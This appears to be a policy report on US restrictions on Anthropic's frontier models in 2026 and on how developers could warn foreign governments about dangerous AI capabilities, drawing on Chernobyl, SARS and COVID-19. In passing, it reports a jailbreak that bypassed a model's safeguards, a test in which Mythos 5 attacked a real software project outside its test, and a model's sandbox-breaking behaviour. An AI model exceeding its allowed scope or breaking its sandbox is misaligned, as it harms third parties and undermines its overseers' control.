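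On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and this included the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he withdrew all the restrictions. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 at first returned only for a set of American organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for foreign partners.

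The order ended a week after the customer sued. A government that needs only a few weeks' head start can use a power that a judge might reject by withdrawing the order before the judge rules. But an honest government might withdraw an order just as quickly because the company had fixed the problem. By the time the order ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

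The dispute also led Anthropic to make several promises to the US government. It will give designated American agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and provide technical staff to help them. It will also notify the agencies of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat intelligence reports before publication. Anthropic made no similar promise to foreign governments, although it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

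### What foreign governments lost and what they could still learn

According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away days later. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 began only in September, more than two months after the controls ended. An order lasting less than three weeks can evidently disrupt foreign testing for much longer, though other delays in the talks may have contributed to the late start.

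The restrictions also covered foreign AI safety institutes. Chatham House thinks this weakened the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis. AISI seems to have recovered its access fairly soon. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a joint review, published in October by AISI and Anthropic, of a July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the test.

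Foreign governments could still read about the problem while the models were off. Anthropic announced the order on the evening it arrived and described the alleged bypass in general terms, and Bloomberg published the government's letter four days later. A two-page notice to AISI would probably have been allowed too, since the licence requirement applied to the models, but AISI couldn't have run Fable 5 to check the notice's claims.

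Anthropic might also have had more trouble writing a notice. The order locked out the company's foreign employees for two weeks after 12 June, so none of them could have lawfully repeated a worrying test during that time. A developer whose best biosecurity researcher is Canadian could not use that researcher to check a new danger found during such an order. It could prepare by making sure that at least two people of different nationalities can run each important test.

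### Mythos 5.1 and the request to test first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it for testing beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) calls this the first time that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI had useful experience with these models, having found in April that a preview version of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

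Anthropic didn't give AISI a reason, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. The company announced that only American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to give access to more partners, including foreign ones. This suggests that US officials had some say over who received the model, but not that they told Anthropic to exclude the British.

That same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The British government pointed to this test when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1. It suggests that Washington had not, at that point, banned all pre-release testing by Britain.

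On 24 September, Politico reported a more general explanation, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

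A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Early British testing of Astra could fit such a policy if American agencies had finished with the model first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. But all three were already public when Politico published its story, so it isn't clear how much testing time AISI lost because of the request.

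It is also uncertain whether the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1 test. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it does, and Politico said Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it so far. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed this. If LBC is right, Anthropic gave up an established practice because officials asked it to, without a legal order.

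The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, said in a speech the next day that Britain had been working with the US government to keep AISI's early access. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked with technology executives.

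Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. His caution was sensible, because neither government has announced anything binding Washington to the arrangement.

Cooperation later resumed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. In December, the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had needed just over five hours to complete a simulated network attack that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says the speed of progress had surprised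 AISI. Even a few months without access could therefore leave a foreign government with a badly outdated idea of what models can do.

The evidence for the September request is weaker than the evidence for the June order. Lutnick's letter is public, but the request is known mainly through unnamed officials, and nobody has published its wording. It might have covered only the models, or also the companies' test results. Even if it covered only the models, a cautious executive might decide that sending test results to London would go against its intent.

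### The American case for reviewing first

The administration made the September request because it wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This argument is serious because a model that finds unknown flaws in common software threatens everyone who uses that software, and each additional group of testers is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. American agencies can also do more than foreign ones if they find a problem, because they have legal power over the developer.

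The government's 30-day head start under the executive order of 2 June follows the same logic. Participation is voluntary. Chatham House says officials had reportedly considered 90 days before companies lobbied for a shorter period.

Some analysts think the United States has a broader interest in going first. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by The Next Web, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

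Most of the harm from this policy falls on allies. British hospitals and American agencies often run the same software, so a flaw that a model finds in American systems probably exists in British ones too. If American officials take a month to repair their own systems and tell nobody, British hospitals stay exposed for that month. Problems are also more likely to go unnoticed if a model is tested only by CAISI, which has a much smaller budget than AISI.

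Outsiders also struggle to check whether the government applies its policy fairly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, objects that the executive order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees first. By contrast, published EU law sets out the AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models. A captured government would give the same reason as an honest one for wanting to see models first, and a secret threshold would make it hard to tell the two apart.

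A fixed end date would help. If American agencies had exactly 30 days and AISI received the model on the thirty-first, the British would at least know from a longer delay that something had changed. Lutnick's June order set no date, and the September request lasted until American agencies finished their tests, however long that took.

The case for letting American agencies review a model first also applies much less to a short notice about the model. The agencies could have exclusive access to the model for a month, while the developer told allied institutes on the first day that the model had passed an agreed threshold for hacking ability. The allies could then watch their networks more closely without being able to run the model. Sharing even that much information might be too risky, but that is a separate question. Neither of the reasons Washington gave in 2026 required keeping the existence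 of a danger secret.

### The Pentagon dispute and the cost of refusing

Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when it received the June letter. The dispute began because Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government retaliated by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Chatham House says no American company had received before. Axios observed that by mid-June, different parts of the government considered Anthropic too dangerous for official use and its models too dangerous for foreigners.

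The government still wanted the technology, and Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A national security directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, so other developers that set limits could expect similar treatment.

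RUSI argues that a company with the Pentagon's designation has little leverage to refuse an officially voluntary request. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public, and investors dislike uncertainty about whether a company can sell its main product. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. After that, the White House could make a polite request and expect companies to comply because they remembered what had happened in June.

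There is no proof that the Pentagon dispute caused either restriction. Officials attributed the June order to the jailbreak. The government also put pressure on developers outside the dispute. OpenAI, which was not on the blacklist, limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in June at the government's request. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these partners as government-approved.

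Anthropic was willing to oppose the government on other matters. It publicly criticised the June order on the day it arrived. It also challenged the designation in court, and won only days before it released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. If officials had already made their request by then, the company did not refuse it even after winning in court.

Anthropic had little to gain by refusing. AISI's tests are voluntary, so the company could skip one without breaking any law, but if it offended the White House, it might have lost another product launch. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A legal duty to notify foreign authorities would similarly give a developer a reason to refuse such a request, because agreeing would break the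 law.

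## National-security objections to warning other countries, and how much a notice needs to say

Security officials would resist a legal duty to notify foreign authorities, many of them for honest reasons. Most of their worries are about what a notice would reveal, so the reply depends largely on how much the developer includes in the notice.

### What security officials could object to

Learning that something is possible can help a rival laboratory more than a page of instructions. Physicists outside the Manhattan Project couldn't be sure that an atomic bomb would work until August 1945, when every government learned that it did. A notice about an AI capability might have the same effect on a smaller scale. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that leaked test results could guide competitors or criminals towards research they hadn't considered promising.

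A rival learns more from a notice when the capability is surprising. Every serious laboratory already knows that AI models can attack computer networks, because AISI publishes results about it, so a rival would learn very little from another alert. A rival could learn more from a notice about an unexpected way to make a pathogen more dangerous, so that notice should name the danger but leave out the method. It would still give the rival some hint, though a rival with a similar model might well find the method anyway.

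Officials could also object that a notice exposes a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anyone who hears about the flaw during that period can start looking for it, and AI can now help them.

But a foreign government that runs the same software also has to repair it, so the waiting period isn't meant to keep the flaw from that government. A notice can also report that a model is good at finding flaws without listing any of them. The objection is strongest when the discovery is itself a flaw in a widely used product, because even naming the product narrows an attacker's search.

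The hardest case is a capability that gives a government a military or intelligence advantage. Suppose the American military has lawful orders to use the network-breaking model against an enemy's missile command. If the enemy hears that such a model exists, it may change its systems. Under the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it secret for spying, and an honest government will sometimes keep it secret. Allies also spy on one another, so notifying an ally can do harm too.

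The national-security objection can be only partly answered. A notice needn't mention targets or operations, and a sensible enemy already assumes that American agencies use the best models they can get. But an exception for whatever a government's leaders call vital to security would defeat the purpose of warning several governments, because a captured government would claim it every time. An honest government therefore has to give up some surprise. It would give up less if the rules let officials delay the details of a notice, but never the notice itself.

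Leaks are a simpler problem. A spy who wants to read a notice will try the recipient with the worst security, so the least secure recipients should get the least information. The developer's own security may be the worst of all. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that AI companies have recently proved hackable, so thieves might steal a discovery directly from the company that made it.

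Finally, intelligence services share secrets on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without the owner's consent. Officials call this originator control, or the third-party rule. A service that breaks it can expect its partners to tell it less. If the National Security Agency (NSA) had warned the company with the network-breaking model that foreign hackers were trying to steal the model, the company couldn't repeat that warning in a notice to Japan without the NSA's consent.

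The company can leave that part out. Unless it has agreed otherwise by contract, it owns the results of its tests and can use the notice to consent to sharing them, for instance by saying that recipients may pass the first page to any national cybersecurity agency. The third-party rule causes much more trouble when one government relays the warning to others. A British agency that hears about a danger from the NSA needs American permission to tell Germany, but if the company had written to AISI directly, AISI would need only the company's permission. The rule is therefore a good reason to prefer parallel notification.

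### What AI safety institutes could share with each other

In a March 2025 paper, Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, asks what the British and American institutes, which are close to the leading developers and know things the others don't, should share with the wider network of institutes. She thinks sharing can build agreement about risks, earn the other members' trust and spread the work of testing among more people.

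For any information that would be useful to share, she asks whether it might contain something a company owns, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide everything else case by case.

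She calls the easiest category "no brainers". It includes lessons about running an institute, standards for testing models and estimating risks, testing software such as AISI's Inspect, and definitions of an AI incident. Those definitions would help governments agree on what should trigger a notice.

The grey area covers early safety research, forecasts of future models' capabilities, test results that the institutes share after a model's release, and detailed testing methods. Testers often need special techniques to make a model reveal its most dangerous capabilities, and a criminal who obtained those techniques could do the same.

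"High trust" information includes pre-release test results, access to unreleased models, and company secrets such as weights. Thurnherr adds detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, because they could show a thief how to steal a model.

A notice about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would fall into this last category, so Thurnherr would by default keep the most valuable kind of warning from the network. Her two main reasons are that leaks could help rival states or criminals, and that companies that share information voluntarily might stop if an institute passed it on.

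The second reason applies less to parallel notification, because the company chooses the words. Thurnherr also says that cooperative relations with companies would matter less if the institutes could compel companies to share. Her lesser worries include the staff time that sharing takes, the difficulty of changing a strategy once others have adopted it, and a research "monoculture". The last could affect warnings, because a mistake in a test that every institute had copied would mislead them all.

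Her ratings are one researcher's provisional judgement about broad categories. She weighs British and American interests but doesn't consider the case where a government wants to bury a warning, which would make telling others more useful. She also expects finer categories to give clearer answers, and thinks institutes might share less detailed reports of cyberattacks more widely. The same reasoning suggests that a developer should split a notice by level of detail, so that other countries can get the least sensitive part immediately.

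### A notice in three layers

The company with the network-breaking model could begin with a bare alert to every authority on an agreed list:

> An unreleased AI model can break into well-defended computer networks with almost no human help. Such attacks could cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Two of our teams found this capability separately. We know of no use of the model outside the company. We sent this alert at 14:00 GMT on 3 March to authorities in the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada.

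These five sentences give the kind of danger, how severe it is, how certain the company is and who else knows. The billion-dollar figure comes from the threshold in California's SB 53, and governments could agree in advance on a few levels of severity like this one. They could also agree on three levels of certainty, one for a single test, one for a result that a second team has repeated and one for a result that outsiders have confirmed.

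| Layer | Contents in this example | Who receives it | Objections it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | The five sentences above and a person to call | Every authority on the list, at the same time | Reproduction, unrepaired weaknesses and leaks, because it contains no method; the third-party rule, because the company owns the information |
| Evidence | The test's design, the number of attempts and successes, human scores on the same test, and any help the model received | Technical staff at institutes with secure systems | Leaks, because few people hold it; reproduction, if the company removes the techniques that drew out the behaviour |
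| Method | Attack code, the exact instructions given to the model and any unrepaired flaws it found | Only the people who must make repairs, each receiving the part they need | Reproduction and unrepaired weaknesses, because foreign governments don't routinely receive it |

A government gives up some military advantage by sharing any of the three layers, though it gives up the least with the bare alert. For the pathogen discussed earlier, the two-page notice contains the first layer and much of the second, and its annex is the third.

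A foreign cybersecurity agency that received only the bare alert could watch its networks more closely, disconnect old systems that don't need to be online, and bring forward planned repairs. It could also ask Washington about the model, and Washington couldn't plausibly claim ignorance, because the alert lists it as a recipient. But the agency couldn't repair a particular flaw or check whether the company was right.

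Companies have a reason to exaggerate, since warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its abilities. A government that reacted to several false alarms would probably ignore the next one, so evidence should follow the notice within days. AISI could also build a new test network and ask the company to run the model against it while AISI's staff watched. This would let the staff judge the claim without holding the model or learning the method.

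The home government would still know the most, because it can often demand all three layers from a company under its control, but the other governments would know enough to start protecting themselves and to ask for more information.

### Proving later what a report said

If most recipients see only an alert, a captured government could later deny that a fuller report ever existed, or publish a softened version of it. The developer can guard against both with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope handed out now and opened later. Scientists used to do something similar with anagrams. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and unscrambled it two years later.

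The developer begins by saving the full report as a file, *m*, and generating a long random number, *r*. It joins the two and runs them through a hash function, *H*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

With a common function called SHA-256, the fingerprint *c* is 256 bits long, or 64 characters when written out. The developer puts *c* in the bare alert and keeps the random number *r* and the report *m* secret. Each recipient records when the alert arrived. When the developer later releases both, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches *c*, the report existed when the alert arrived and nobody has changed it since.

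The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the report. Because the form is short and standard, somebody might otherwise be able to guess what it says. If they suspected that it named one of ten encryption methods, they could calculate ten fingerprints and see which one matched. The random number *r* prevents this because they can't calculate the fingerprints without it.

Forging a match is also impractical. With the best publicly known methods, finding a different file that fits an existing SHA-256 fingerprint would take about 2^256 attempts. A dishonest developer who wanted to prepare two reports with the same fingerprint and choose between them later would still need about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

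The developer should make a separate commitment for each layer, each with its own random number. It could then open the evidence after a month and leave the method sealed for years. If officials released a censored version of the evidence, its fingerprint wouldn't match the commitment, and the recipients would know somebody had altered it.

A commitment doesn't show that the report was true or complete. A dishonest company could also commit to several contradictory reports and open only the one that suited it, so each notice should include one numbered commitment per layer. If the home government seized the only copy of the report, the other governments would have a fingerprint of a report they could never read, so someone outside the home government's reach needs to keep a copy of the file and the random number.

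AI might also weaken the mathematics behind the commitment. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing fingerprints from two hash functions with different designs, since a forger would then have to defeat both. Recipients should also keep their own dated records instead of relying only on digital signatures, because many signatures use older methods that discoveries by AI companies have recently cast doubt on.

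### The encryption disclosures of December 2026

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office disclosed that AI companies had privately told the US government about weaknesses they had discovered in encryption already in use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers.

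Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that the agencies didn't identify the companies or the algorithms. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several common methods but doesn't say that anyone has broken them.

Some people confused this warning with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Unreleased Claude models had helped find a theoretical attack on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points. These problems underlie two of the new post-quantum standards. Alliancy's *Washington et Berlin appellent à migrer d'urgence vers un chiffrement* cites the cryptographer Chris Peikert as saying that the attack would need a quantum computer the size of a galaxy. Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it for others to examine.

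A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a discovery separate from Anthropic's research, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), agreed. He said the other discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in current use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's.

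### Who knew about the encryption weakness

Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't say when, so the agency may have known for weeks or heard only hours before the public did. It is also unclear how much the Americans told the agency. Whitehouse spoke confidently about the danger, which suggests that he had seen some evidence or trusted somebody who had.

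When Whitehouse was asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA". The third-party rule would produce the same answer, though he didn't mention it.

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, also knew. Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, interviewed its chief executive, Matthew Prince, on 1 December. He told her that none of the breakthroughs AI companies had announced so far would compromise modern encryption, and that anyone who did find something that would should share it very carefully with "critical parties". The next day he wrote on X that Cloudflare had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal". He may have spoken hypothetically on 1 December because he knew nothing yet, or because he had promised to keep quiet.

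Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, issued its own advice on 3 December. According to Presse Augsburg's *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, the BSI said that AI might produce results, public or not, that endangered encryption. The agency may have been taking a general precaution, or it may have known more and worded its advice carefully. No public evidence shows whether Washington briefed the BSI or any ally besides Britain.

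According to ExecutiveGov, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had jointly warned about AI's effect on cyberattacks in June 2026. Only American agencies signed the December statement, though they may still have told the other partners privately.

The British learned of the weakness through a relay, which evidently worked in this case. There is no sign the American government tried to suppress anything. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a captured government would have had a strong reason to keep the discovery inside the agency. Nobody has published the date when the companies first reported the weakness, so outsiders can't tell how long the NSA knew about it before the British did.

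### What people could do without the details

Several organisations acted on very little information. Cloudflare, which had at least received a briefing, moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. The NCSC kept its existing timetable but told organisations that the dates weren't optional. Organisations can upgrade without knowing which algorithm has the weakness, because the replacements are ready. Recipients of an alert about a pathogen with no known treatment could do less.

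The public alert also caused much confusion. Prince told his followers to assume that the discoveries affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used methods. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell by as much as 14% after his posts, from about $59,300 to $50,900. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

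A confidential alert wouldn't move markets unless it leaked, but officials who read it could be just as confused. The American announcement left out much of what the bare alert above contains. It didn't say who else knew or how confident the companies were in their findings. The only two statements about severity gave different impressions. The NSA called the threat "significant" and, on the same day, joined the other agencies in saying that it was neither immediate nor widespread. The announcement could have clarified all three points without naming an algorithm.

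Outsiders have little chance of learning the missing details now. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the people who know the details have sworn secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted one short statement late on 3 December, with no technical details.

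There is a good case for keeping the algorithm secret, since attackers who knew which one it was would know where to point their own models. The American agencies expect criminals and hostile states to have similar AI capabilities eventually, so secrecy gives defenders time to upgrade. Upgrading might take three months for a software flaw, but it could take many years for encryption. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030 and everyone else by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

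If officials withheld every warning until the repairs were complete, a captured government could keep its advantage for most of a decade. Waiting would also hurt people whose encrypted messages spies have already copied, since no upgrade protects the copies. An alert that doesn't disclose the method still lets other countries start upgrading.

The AI companies could still publish a cryptographic commitment to their original reports to the NSA. When the details come out, nobody could then revise those reports without being detected. The commitment wouldn't prove that the companies had the findings before 2 December, because it would carry only the date of its own publication.

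## How international warning systems have coped with governments that wanted silence

Countries have built international warning systems for nuclear accidents, epidemics and software flaws, and several proposals for AI borrow from them. Some governments have tried to keep bad news out of these systems. A government can easily do this by sending nothing if it is the only one able to send the warning, but it is harder if several parties have the same information from the start.

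| System | Who sends the warning | Who receives it | Who can withhold it | How others might find out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention (1986) | The government responsible for the site | The IAEA and the countries at risk | That government | Radiation monitors abroad |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | The government of the affected country | The World Health Organization (WHO), then other governments | That government, and for a time WHO | Sick travellers, doctors and news reports |
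| Nuclear test-ban monitoring | Stations in about 90 countries | A data centre in Vienna, then every member state | A host country, for the stations on its territory | Stations in other countries |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since September 2026) | The manufacturer | A national team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The manufacturer; the national team can delay sharing | Victims and researchers who notice an attack |

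### Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. No general treaty required Moscow to warn other countries. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents, shows that Soviet leaders at first received false reports. The plant's director told Moscow that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, said that the core was cooling and nobody needed to leave the nearby city. The leaders decided to evacuate the city only after learning that the accident was much worse.

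Officials at each level probably softened the news before passing it up. A foreign government that relies on another government to relay the news receives all these errors, even if the people at the top are honest. This is a good reason to send foreign governments the engineers' own findings.

Sweden discovered the accident on the Monday. At 7:30 that morning, the operations manager at the Forsmark nuclear plant learned that detectors had reacted to an employee's shoes, according to the Kyiv Post. The plant sent about 800 people away as a precaution. But its staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings, and the workers who set off the alarms had just walked across open ground.

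The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the next few hours. The institute heard about Forsmark at around 10 a.m., and reports of raised radiation soon came in from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland and Denmark. At 12:15 p.m. Sweden's defence research institute learned of the suspected leak and analysed the latest filter from its air sampler in Stockholm. The mixture of radioactive substances on it could only have come from a reactor accident. Weather data showed the air had passed over Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics. By about 1 p.m. the researchers had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

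Soviet nuclear officials at first said they knew of no incident, according to RFE/RL. Later that day the official news agency, Tass, admitted that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called Tass's statement unprecedented.

The admission didn't end the secrecy. On 30 April the foreign ministry closed Kyiv to diplomats and foreign journalists, according to reports in the archives of the Bulgarian news agency BTA. By 8 May the health ministry had approved radiation exposure limits ten times higher than before, and up to fifty times higher in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and former member of the Soviet parliament who copied the secret records, believes the new limits explain why hospitals suddenly discharged so many of the more than 10,000 people they had admitted.

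A captured government could do the same with AI by raising the threshold for a dangerous capability after a model has crossed it. Several governments should set the threshold together, so that no government can change it alone.

The Soviet government also struggled to be believed when it told the truth. American intelligence agencies considered its figure of two deaths preposterous, but the National Security Archive notes that two people had died on the first day.

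Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident without Moscow's cooperation because the wind carried radioactive fallout there, but a dangerous AI capability leaves no similar evidence for other countries to detect until somebody uses it.

Some of Sweden's permanent monitoring stations had begun to record higher radiation levels on 27 April, a day before the alarm at Forsmark. Sweden identified a reactor accident using air samplers it kept to detect other countries' nuclear weapons tests. A country with good instruments can detect dangers it wasn't looking for, but only if someone reads the instruments.

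### The 1986 convention and nuclear weapons

Governments agreed on a treaty five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. Under the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), a government must "forthwith notify" the countries that an accident might affect, either directly or through the IAEA. It must also tell the IAEA, which has to inform the other members immediately. The government must then provide details such as the cause, the expected path of the radioactive material and the measures it has taken.

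The duty applies if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could threaten safety in another country. It covers reactors "wherever located", which should include military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste facilities and the transport of nuclear material. It does not cover nuclear weapons. Under the convention, governments "may notify" others of accidents outside the duty, but don't have to. In an IAEA record of countries' declarations, Egypt cites statements by France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States that they were ready to report such accidents voluntarily.

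The convention would therefore be a poor template for the network-breaking model, which resembles a weapon more than a power station. An AI treaty that copied it would have the same military loophole as existing incident rules. But the convention's narrow scope may have made it easier for governments to accept. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counts 133 parties, including a few international organisations.

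The convention also sets no penalty for a government that fails to notify, and no article lets the IAEA issue an alert based on somebody else's report. Members can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if they can't settle it within a year, and a country can opt out of this procedure when it joins.

Two of the convention's smaller provisions would be worth copying. Every member must have a contact point available at all times, and a similar rule would have helped OpenAI when it tried to warn Australia. Recipients may also use the detailed information they receive without restriction, unless the sender gave it in confidence. This reverses the third-party rule in intelligence work and would let a safety institute pass on an AI warning without first asking permission.

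### SARS and the rules that followed

China's handling of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, showed how little WHO could do if it waited for official reports. The first known patients fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. Under Chinese rules, such an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry announced it. On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease that had reportedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. WHO asked the government about it, and the next day Chinese officials reported about 300 cases and five deaths.

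Later that month a doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried SARS to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The disease eventually killed 774 people worldwide. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing were treating far more patients than the health minister had admitted. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the city's mayor, and raised its count of confirmed cases in Beijing from 37 to 339.

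China hadn't broken the international reporting rules by staying silent, because at the time they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A fixed list of known dangers doesn't cover new ones, and an AI law that listed only hacking and biological weapons would have the same weakness.

WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005 and amended them in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current text. Article 6 requires a government to notify WHO of any event that may become an international emergency, whatever the disease, within 24 hours of assessing the information. A government can therefore postpone the deadline by delaying the assessment.

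Article 9 lets WHO consider unofficial reports, such as the email about Guangdong. It also requires other governments to report risks they find outside their territory, for example when an infected traveller arrives. But WHO must consult the affected government and try to verify an unofficial report before acting on it. It may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified", which wouldn't reassure an employee thinking of reporting an AI company.

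Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses the offer and the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries. Before the 2024 amendments, the text said only that WHO "may" do so. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them.

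Under Article 11 of the International Health Regulations, WHO normally does not share a government's notification with other countries until it has confirmed international spread, declared an emergency or found that one of a few other conditions applies. This protection makes governments more willing to report early, but it leaves their neighbours uninformed for longer.

An AI hub with similar rules could accept an employee's report about the network-breaking model. But if it then had to ask the home government for verification, a captured government could deny the report and would also learn that someone had talked. WHO can sometimes check a denial against cases in other countries, but an AI hub could check one only if the employee had sent test results. The hub should therefore be able to alert its members before it contacts the home government.

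### The first weeks of COVID-19

COVID-19 gave the revised rules their hardest test.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals an internal notice about unexplained pneumonia, and copies leak online. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns colleagues in a private chat. |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases on its website, where WHO's office in China finds the statement. |
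| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks the Chinese government for verification. |
| 3 January | Chinese officials tell WHO about 44 cases. Police in Wuhan reprimand Li for spreading rumours. |
| 5 January | WHO publishes its first notice about the outbreak. |
| 11 January | A team in Shanghai publishes the virus's genome. Government laboratories soon release theirs. |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China. |
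| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people. |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency. |

The rules worked to some extent. WHO acted on information that the Chinese government hadn't sent it, asked for verification within a day, and told the world about the outbreak less than a week after Wuhan's announcement. It had taken months to learn as much about SARS. But the government took about two days to answer WHO, and Article 10 allows only one.

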